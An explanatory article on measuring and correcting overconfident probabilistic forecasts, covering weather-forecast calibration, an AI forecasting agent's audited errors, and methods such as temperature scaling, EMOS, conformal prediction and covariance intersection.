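Bickel and Kim collected 169,163 rain forecasts that The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, issued for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. Its meteorologists adjusted computer guidance for the first several days. In short-range forecasts, probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low probabilities were not. When the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Even if correlation made the 4,930 such forecasts equivalent to only a tenth as many independent ones, chance would explain a gap of about 5 points, not 14.5. The forecasts were underconfident, because the forecasters had good reason to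 be surer that the day would stay dry. Bickel and Kim suggest that the software may have caused this, since forecasters changed a description of the weather and the program then adjusted the probability.

Calibration was much worse for forecasts made seven or more days ahead, which the meteorologists rarely adjusted. The computer guidance also rarely gave a 50% chance of rain. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 95 gave 50% and 4,082 gave 60%. Weather is harder to predict that far ahead, but a calibrated system would respond by giving probabilities closer to the long-term average.

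FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a forecasting agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 that seemed too cautious. In October 2025 the agent had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It calculated a turnout of 1.34 million from the primary, but called the method unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted. The agent also gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year. The Council adopted one in November, by a route the agent had described.

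FutureSearch calls this underconfidence because the agent gave too little weight to its own analysis. In calibration terms, however, an 8% forecast is a confident "no". If events given that forecast happen much more than 8% of the time, the agent is overconfident, and the reliability diagram will have a point on the left above the diagonal. The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts had the opposite error.

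The cases don't show which error the agent makes overall. They come from an audit of its 130 worst forecasts, and selecting the worst forecasts will make any forecaster look bad. Even if a calibrated agent gives each of 1,000 events an 8% chance, about 80 of them will happen. The audit also includes a plain case of overconfidence, in which the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year. It fell by about 5%. Comparing the agent with The Weather Channel would require the outcomes of all the agent's forecasts at each stated probability.

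### Rare and distant events

Feedback works for rain forecasts because rain is common and the outcome is known within days. Rare events require far more cases. If the stated risk is 1% and the true risk is 2%, an evaluator needs about 1,000 independent cases for an 84% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If both risks are a hundred times smaller, the evaluator needs about 100,000 cases.

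A system with no recorded failures may still fail much more often than its developer claims. If each case has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A system with no failures in 1,000 cases could therefore still have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times as high as a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. Pooling similar events from many places adds fewer independent cases than events, because one heatwave or software fault can affect many places at once.

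For distant events, the outcomes arrive too late to be useful for detecting overconfidence. The online essay *Overconfident Pessimism* attributes weather forecasters' accuracy to frequent feedback, and contrasts them with scientists who predict technology 5 or 30 years ahead. When untrained people give a range they are 80% sure of, it typically contains the true value only 30% to 40% of the time. Asking for the low and high ends separately raises this to nearly 60%, so the ranges are still too narrow.

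The essay argues that practice on short-term questions should help with long-term ones, because most people start out far too confident about both. A reader objected that there was little evidence for this, and the author agreed that he knew of no study that had tested it. He suggested building long-term forecasts from smaller parts that people can check sooner. But the forecast also depends on how the parts fit together, including whether their errors are independent, and on whether past relationships will still hold decades later.

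## How overconfidence is corrected

Like the tests, most corrections need a record of past predictions and their outcomes. They measure how far the stated confidence was off in that record and adjust new predictions accordingly. This works only while new cases resemble the old ones. The corrections differ mainly in how they assume new cases resemble old ones, and in how quickly they adapt when the resemblance ends.

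### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores fₖ by a single number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(fₖ/T) / Σ e^(fᵣ/T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. To fit T, a developer takes labelled cases that the model didn't train on and finds the value that minimizes the log loss. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Like the Brier score, it is a proper score, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Dividing every class's score by T doesn't change which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. A few hundred cases are usually enough because T is the only number to fit.

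Suppose a classifier with two classes has a score difference of 3 on every case. It states 95% confidence but is right only 82% of the time. Dividing the scores by the best temperature, 3/ln(0.82/0.18) or about 2, lowers the stated confidence to 82%. The method assumes that one temperature suits every case. If half the cases instead have a score difference of 1, for which the classifier states 73% and is right 73% of the time, the best single temperature is about 1.7. The cases with a difference of 3 then get 85%, which is still too high, and those with a difference of 1, which were calibrated before, get 64%. A fixed temperature also can't adapt to new conditions, so one fitted on clear satellite images did not help with cloudy images.

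Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose ten held-out cases, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means the event happened. Wherever the frequency falls as the score rises, the method merges neighbouring cases and averages their outcomes. The two lowest scores get a probability of 0%, the next three get 33%, the next three get 67% and the top two get 100%.

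The last figure shows the method's weakness, because two cases are too few to justify certainty. Manokhin and Grønhaug fitted isotonic regression to 21 classifiers on separate calibration data. Isotonic regression reduced the Brier score by an average of 3.74% but slightly increased the log loss, which is infinite if an event given a probability of zero happens. A variant called Venn–Abers fits the curve twice, once as if the event will happen in the new case and once as if it won't, and combines the two results. In the example, a new case with the highest score would get 75% instead of 100%. Venn–Abers reduced the log loss by an average of 14%.

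The strongest classifiers seldom benefited from any correction, and isotonic regression could make them worse. This may be partly because the calibration cases had to be taken from the training data, so the corrected models were trained on fewer examples.

### Ensemble model output statistics

MOS corrects single forecasts and states the same error every day. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) also uses the ensemble's spread, so its ranges can be wider on uncertain days. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method. It replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

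mean = a + b x̄

variance = c + d S²

where x̄ is the ensemble mean and S² the ensemble variance. The coefficients a and b correct bias, as in MOS. If the ensemble has half the correct spread every day, its variance is a quarter of what it should be, and the fit gives c = 0 and d = 4. If the spread is right for errors in the starting state but leaves out a model error with a variance of 0.5, the fit gives c = 0.5 and d = 1. If the spread contains no information about the error, d falls to about zero and the range has the same width every day.

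The forecaster chooses the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over recent forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues tested this method on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, using a five-member ensemble. They examined ranges that should contain 66.7% of outcomes, the share expected to fall between the lowest and highest forecasts of a reliable five-member ensemble.

| Forecast | Temperature: coverage | Temperature: average width | Pressure: coverage | Pressure: average width |
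|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 °C | 53.9% | 3.93 mb |
| Ensemble with bias removed from each member | 31.1% | 2.44 °C | 40.7% | 2.77 mb |
| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 °C | 65.9% | 4.71 mb |

Removing bias alone made the pressure ranges worse because it pulled the members closer together. EMOS corrected both faults, even though its range was narrower than the raw one in 28% of the pressure forecasts. The test covered only 39 days, and pressure at neighbouring stations is strongly correlated, so the small remaining gaps from 66.7% mean little. The rise from 28.7% to 68.6% is much too large to be chance.

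Each member of this ensemble had its own weight instead of the common b, so the regression could allow for shared errors. Three of the five members started from analyses by the same American centre, and their forecasts had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with one another. For a forecast on 25 May, the EMOS weights were 0.38 for the best of the three and −0.16 and 0.01 for the others, so the three counted roughly as one source.

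For pressure, fitting periods shorter than 30 days gave ranges that were too narrow, because the coefficients fitted chance features of a few days. With periods longer than about 45 days, accuracy slowly declined, presumably because the model's bias changes with the season. Gneiting and colleagues chose 40 days. The method assumes a normal distribution, which doesn't suit rain, and it corrects each place separately, so it doesn't predict whether the temperature forecasts for two towns will be wrong in the same direction.

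### Results for AI weather models

Corrections designed for physics-based models also work for AI models. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) applied the Australian weather bureau's existing system to ECMWF's deterministic AI model without changing any settings. The system removes the average bias of the past 30 days and converts the forecasts into probabilities of passing set thresholds. It then sorts the past month's probabilities into seven groups and moves each new probability towards the frequency observed in its group.

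Accuracy improved about as much as it did for the physics-based models, in some cases by the equivalent of a few days of lead time. Some bias remained when Trotta and colleagues checked the forecasts against 569 weather stations. The system had learned its corrections from a gridded analysis, which has its own biases. Bias also changed with lead time, perhaps because a correction for a ten-day forecast has to rely on older outcomes.

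Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles at 9,246 stations in autumn 2025. Both raw ensembles were much too narrow for wind speed. Their CRPS was worse than that of a simple forecast made from the 50 latest wind readings at each station, probably in part because a grid of 9 or 30 kilometres can't represent local terrain. After correction with EMOS, using a distribution that excludes negative wind speeds, both were significantly better than the simple forecast up to day 11. Before correction, the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. After correction, the physics-based ensemble was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15.

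EMOS greatly reduced the shortfall in spread but didn't eliminate it. Kocsis and Baran fitted it to the previous 60 days because 30 days gave unstable results at lead times beyond ten days. Even then, a few extremely high winds in the fitting period could produce absurd coefficients, so Kocsis and Baran had to add a penalty for large coefficients.

EMOS can also get extremes wrong in other ways. Wessel and colleagues fitted it to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to those from 2022. The original forecasts predicted too few heat records, and the corrected ones predicted too many. Ordinary days dominate the fit, so a normal distribution can match them well and still have the wrong tail. The forecasting model may also have changed between 2019 and 2022.

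Centres that combine models can correct each model's forecasts before combining them, correct the combined forecast, or do both. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) applies EMOS separately to a physics-based and an AI ensemble before mixing their probabilities 80 to 20, and also examines correcting the mixture afterwards. The second correction can help because averaging calibrated forecasts tends to produce underconfident ones. For example, if two calibrated forecasters with different information each give an 80% chance of rain, the average is 80%, but the true chance is often higher.

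### Covariance inflation

The ensemble Kalman filter needs a correction while it runs, because too little spread in one update makes it ignore the next observations. Covariance inflation moves every member away from the ensemble mean:

new xᵢ = x̄ + √λ (xᵢ − x̄)

The mean stays the same and the variance grows by a factor of λ. With λ = 1.21, each member ends up 10% further from the mean.

Forecasters can choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the smallest errors. They can also estimate it from the observations. If P is the ensemble variance and R the error variance of the observations, the average squared gap D between the forecast mean and the observations should be λP + R, so

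λ = (D − R)/P

*Inflation*, a guide from the US University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), describes adaptive versions of inflation that give each variable its own factor and adjust it as observations arrive. Where observations stop, the factor can't adapt, so UCAR recommends reducing its excess over 1 by a tenth before each update. UCAR also warns that factors that stay above about 20 everywhere are a sign of trouble.

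The estimate uses only the size of the gap, so it can't be used to identify the cause. Suppose P = 0.5 and R = 1, so the average squared gap should be 1.5. If the average is actually 2, the estimate is λ = 2, but four different faults could produce this result.

| Cause of the larger gap | Effect of doubling the ensemble variance |
|---|---|
| A small ensemble has lost half of its variance | Restores the correct variance |
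| Model error adds 0.5 to the forecast's error variance | Gives the right total, but perhaps in the wrong places |
| Every forecast is 0.7 degrees too warm | Leaves the forecast too warm |
| The observations have an error variance of 1.5, not 1 | Spoils an ensemble that was right |

In the last case, the filter should give the observations a weight of 0.25. It gives them 0.33 before inflation and 0.5 after, so inflation makes the weighting worse. Inflation also can't represent an error that every ensemble member shares, because it only enlarges existing differences between members.

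According to UCAR, widening the ensemble before the update mainly corrects overconfidence caused by model error, while widening it afterwards mainly corrects overconfidence caused by having too few members. In tests on a simple artificial system, widening after the update worked well only when the model had no errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of a prediction range, without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution. The simplest version has three steps.

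1. Take n past cases that played no part in building the model, and calculate the size of the error in each.
2. Sort the errors. For 90% ranges, find the one in place 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
3. Use that error as the margin on both sides of each new forecast.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. If the 99 old errors and the new one are ranked by size, the new one is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the outcome. This holds even for a poor model, although its ranges will be wide. A 90% range needs at least nine past cases and a 99% range at least 99, because with fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of past errors.

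Consecutive days of weather are not exchangeable, as independent cases from an unchanging distribution would be. If the typical error grows by half after the fitting period and errors follow a normal distribution, intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes cover only 73%. Correlation makes coverage depend more on which past errors happened to be in the sample. With 99 independent past errors, coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If correlation makes those 99 errors worth only nine independent ones, the standard deviation rises to about 9 points.

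The guarantee is also an average over all cases. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has memorized 90% of a population. It can reach 90% coverage while being wrong about everyone else.

A fixed margin does not take into account the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. An alternative method starts from the model's stated range and measures how far each past outcome fell outside it, counting outcomes inside as negative distances. It sorts these distances and pads both ends of each new range by the distance at the rank needed for the target coverage, which is the share of outcomes that should fall within the ranges. *Km-scale dynamical downscaling through conformalized latent diffusion models* (2025) used this method for an overconfident AI model that adds fine detail to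 ERA5 over Italy, and coverage improved markedly. Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues (2024), in *Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction*, had earlier used conformal prediction to add error bars to an AI model for the Nordic region.

### Conformal prediction after a shift

If only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), a forecaster can give more weight to past errors on inputs that have become more common. Suppose 20 of 200 past cases were storms, and storms now make up half of new cases. Each stormy case gets a weight of 5 and each calm one a weight of 0.56. The weighted sample carries only about as much information as 72 equally weighted cases. The method fails if errors in storms have also become larger, or if the past data lack the kind of input being forecast.

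Zhou and colleagues deal with unknown shifts by collecting a small labelled sample from the new population. They use half of it to train a second "audit" model to predict when the original classifier will be right. They then use its predictions to revise the classifier's probabilities, and calibrate the revised probabilities on the other half. For each case, the method gives a set of possible answers, which tends to be larger where the classifier is unreliable. It guarantees how often, on average, these sets contain the right answer in the new population, but only while that population stays the same. In fraud detection, their motivating example, criminals keep changing their methods, so the sample would soon be out of date.

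### An online correction for weather forecasts

Asch and colleagues used a version that keeps learning as outcomes arrive. It adds a padding c to both ends of the raw range and changes c after every outcome:

new c = old c + η (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the padded range and 0 otherwise, α is the intended share of misses, and η is the step size. For 90% ranges, α is 0.1, so each miss adds 0.9 of a step to the padding and each hit removes 0.1 of a step. The table shows an invented series of one-day forecasts with a step size of 1 °C.

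| Day | Raw range | Padding | Issued range | Outcome | Next padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18–22 °C | 0.0 | 18.0–22.0 °C | 23.0 °C, miss | 0.9 |
| 2 | 19–23 °C | 0.9 | 18.1–23.9 °C | 23.5 °C, hit | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20–24 °C | 0.8 | 19.2–24.8 °C | 25.0 °C, miss | 1.7 |
| 4 | 18–21 °C | 1.7 | 16.3–22.7 °C | 20.0 °C, hit | 1.6 |

Each miss increases the padding by as much as nine hits reduce it, so the padding stays level only when one forecast in ten misses. If the raw ranges are too wide, the padding becomes negative and narrows them.

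The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After T outcomes, the total change in the padding is η times the sum of (miss − α). Dividing by ηT gives

share of misses = α + (final c − initial c) / (ηT)

The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that the padding stays bounded, which it does if temperatures are bounded. Once the padded range covers every possible temperature, no forecast can miss, so the padding can only shrink. Once the padding is so negative that the range is empty, every forecast counts as a miss, so the padding can only grow. The argument holds for any sequence of outcomes, so they need not be exchangeable or independent.

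A forecast five days ahead takes five days to check, so its outcome can affect only the forecasts issued after that. Asch and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives a delay of τ days. If the raw ranges and the outcomes all lie within an interval of width b, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(b + τη) / (ηT)

With an interval of 60 °C, a step of 1 °C and five-day forecasts, this limit is 6.5 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes. Coverage usually converges much faster than in this worst case.

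Asch and colleagues adjusted the range's coverage level instead of its width in degrees, so that one step size would suit every climate. They raised the level by 0.9 percentage points after each miss and lowered it by 0.1 points after each hit. They then took the padding for that level from the previous year's errors.

The method was applied to GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS forecasts for 2022 to 2024, whose raw ranges mostly had too little coverage. Averaged over the globe, the corrected coverage matched the target almost exactly at every level, from narrow ranges to wide ones, and at lead times from one to 15 days. Coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month. Figures that precise must combine many places, because 30 forecasts for one place can give coverage only in steps of 3.3 points. The CRPS hardly changed, and the ratio of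 spread to error generally improved.

EMOS also improved calibration in most cases but left larger gaps between stated and actual coverage than the conformal method did. The comparison probably understates what EMOS can do, because Asch and colleagues fitted it to the most recent 30 days, whereas the conformal method used a year of errors. They ran NeuralGCM every three days and AIFS-ENS twice a week, so if the 30 days were calendar days, the four temperature coefficients for each place came from about ten forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues and Kocsis and Baran both found that short fitting periods cause problems. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned EMOS might have been a stronger competitor, though it would still have no coverage guarantee.

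### Limits of the online correction

The correction works only while outcomes keep arriving. If a weather station closes, the padding stays at its last value, even if the forecasts get worse. The correction also needs time to respond to a sudden shift. If half of all outcomes start to fall outside the ranges, a step of 0.1 °C initially increases the padding by an average of 0.04 °C per forecast, so adding 2 °C takes at least 50 forecasts. A step of 1 °C would be ten times as fast, but every ordinary miss would add 0.9 °C to both ends of the range.

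Correct long-run coverage also doesn't ensure that the ranges are reliable on a particular day. If one day in ten is stormy, and the ranges contain the outcome on every calm day but never in a storm, coverage is exactly 90%. The narrowing after nine hits cancels the widening after one miss, so the padding never settles at a higher level. For days above the 95th percentile, Asch and colleagues found that the correction improved temperature coverage but left it short of the target, and helped little with heavy precipitation. Some of the shortfall comes from selecting days by their outcome, not from overconfidence.

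The padding is the same at both ends of the range, so a forecast that is always too warm gets a wider range instead of a cooler one. Padding each end by its own amount would probably help. Asch and colleagues also correct each place, variable and lead time separately, so the guarantee doesn't extend to regional averages.

### Discounting correlated sources

Correcting each source separately doesn't prevent double counting when someone combines them. If the correlation between their errors is known, the simplest remedy is to discount the evidence by the ratio of the effective sample size to the actual one:

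κ = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the earlier example, five reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, gave a probability of 80% if they were copies and 99.9% if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the discount is 1/3, so the five reports count as 1.67. Even odds become 4^1.67, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%.

Bara shows that this discount is exact if the errors are normally distributed, with the same variance and the same correlation between every pair. For other evidence, including the yes-or-no reports in this example, it is an approximation. Estimating ρ requires past cases where the truth is known and every source gave an answer. The discount fails if the correlation is different in new cases, or if a group of sources copy each other and the average correlation doesn't reflect it.

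Recording where each report came from can supply part of this information. If the record shows that a new report was produced only from reports already counted, the probability should not change. If two reports used the same document, the record shows that they are linked, but the strength of the link has to be estimated from data. A language model asked to summarize a report may correct it with knowledge from its training, so the summary isn't necessarily based on the report alone. Bara used fictional companies in his experiment so that the model would have no information about them beyond the memos.

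### Covariance intersection

When the correlation is unknown, covariance intersection gives a combined estimate that is safe for any correlation. Julier and Uhlmann introduced it in 1997. Suppose two sources give estimates a and b with error variances P_a and P_b. The usual rule for independent sources is

1/P = 1/P_a + 1/P_b

Covariance intersection uses weights that add up to 1:

1/P = ω/P_a + (1 − ω)/P_b

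x = P [ω a/P_a + (1 − ω) b/P_b]

where x is the combined estimate, P is its stated variance and ω lies between 0 and 1. The user normally chooses ω to make P as small as possible.

The reason it is safe is easiest to see when both sources have a variance of 1. The combined estimate is then ωa + (1 − ω)b, with a true error variance of

ω² + (1 − ω)² + 2ω(1 − ω)ρ

The actual variance is largest when ρ = 1, where it equals (ω + 1 − ω)² = 1. The stated variance is also 1, so it is never smaller than the actual variance.

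Suppose two wind forecasts give 8 and 12 metres per second, each with a typical error of 2. With equal weights, the independent rule and covariance intersection both give a combined forecast of 10, but the estimated typical error is 1.41 under the independent rule and 2 under covariance intersection.

| True correlation | Actual typical error | 90% range, independence assumed | 90% range, covariance intersection |
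|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 90% coverage | 98% coverage |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 82% coverage | 94% coverage |
| 1 | 2.00 | 76% coverage | 90% coverage |

If the two sources are in fact independent, covariance intersection gives a range 41% wider than necessary. The excess grows with the number of sources. For sixteen independent forecasts, each with a typical error of 2, the method would still give an error of 2, although their average has a typical error of 0.5.

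For a single quantity, covariance intersection never gives a smaller error estimate than the better source does. It helps more when each source is more accurate for a different quantity. Suppose one source measures the east–west wind with a variance of 1 and the north–south wind with a variance of 4, and the other does the reverse. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 for each component. The total variance is then 3.2, which is lower than the 5 from either source alone but twice the total of 1.6 that would be justified if the sources were independent.

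Partial knowledge of the correlation allows a smaller stated error. In the wind example, anyone who can show that the correlation is at most 0.5 can safely state an error of 1.73 instead of 2. Bara cites a 2026 extension of covariance intersection that uses this kind of information. The method still relies on each source's stated variance, so if both sources understate their errors, the combined estimate can be overconfident too.

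### Matching the correction to the cause

| Cause of overconfidence | Correction | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on observations receives forecasts | MOS | Archived forecasts from the same model, with outcomes |
| Researchers analyse predictions as if they were measurements | Prediction-powered inference | A random sample with both predictions and true outcomes |
| A classifier is too confident on familiar inputs | Temperature scaling or isotonic regression | Labelled cases not used in training; isotonic regression needs more of them |
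| An ensemble is biased or too narrow | EMOS | Forecasts and outcomes from at least the past 30 to 60 days |
| A Kalman filter loses spread | Covariance inflation | Current observations with known error variances |
| The mix of inputs changes | Weighted conformal prediction | Past errors, and a sample of new inputs that overlap with the old ones |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes changes once | Recalibration, with an audit model if needed | Labelled cases from the new population |
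| Conditions keep changing | Online conformal prediction | A steady supply of outcomes |
| Sources share errors, and the correlation is known | Discount by effective sample size | Past errors of all the sources on the same cases |
| Several reports repeat one source | Records of origin | A truthful record of what each report used |
| Sources may share errors, and the correlation is unknown | Covariance intersection | An error variance for each source that is not too small |
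| A model's errors come from its own training data | Held-out data or cross-fitting | Cases that played no part in any fitting step |
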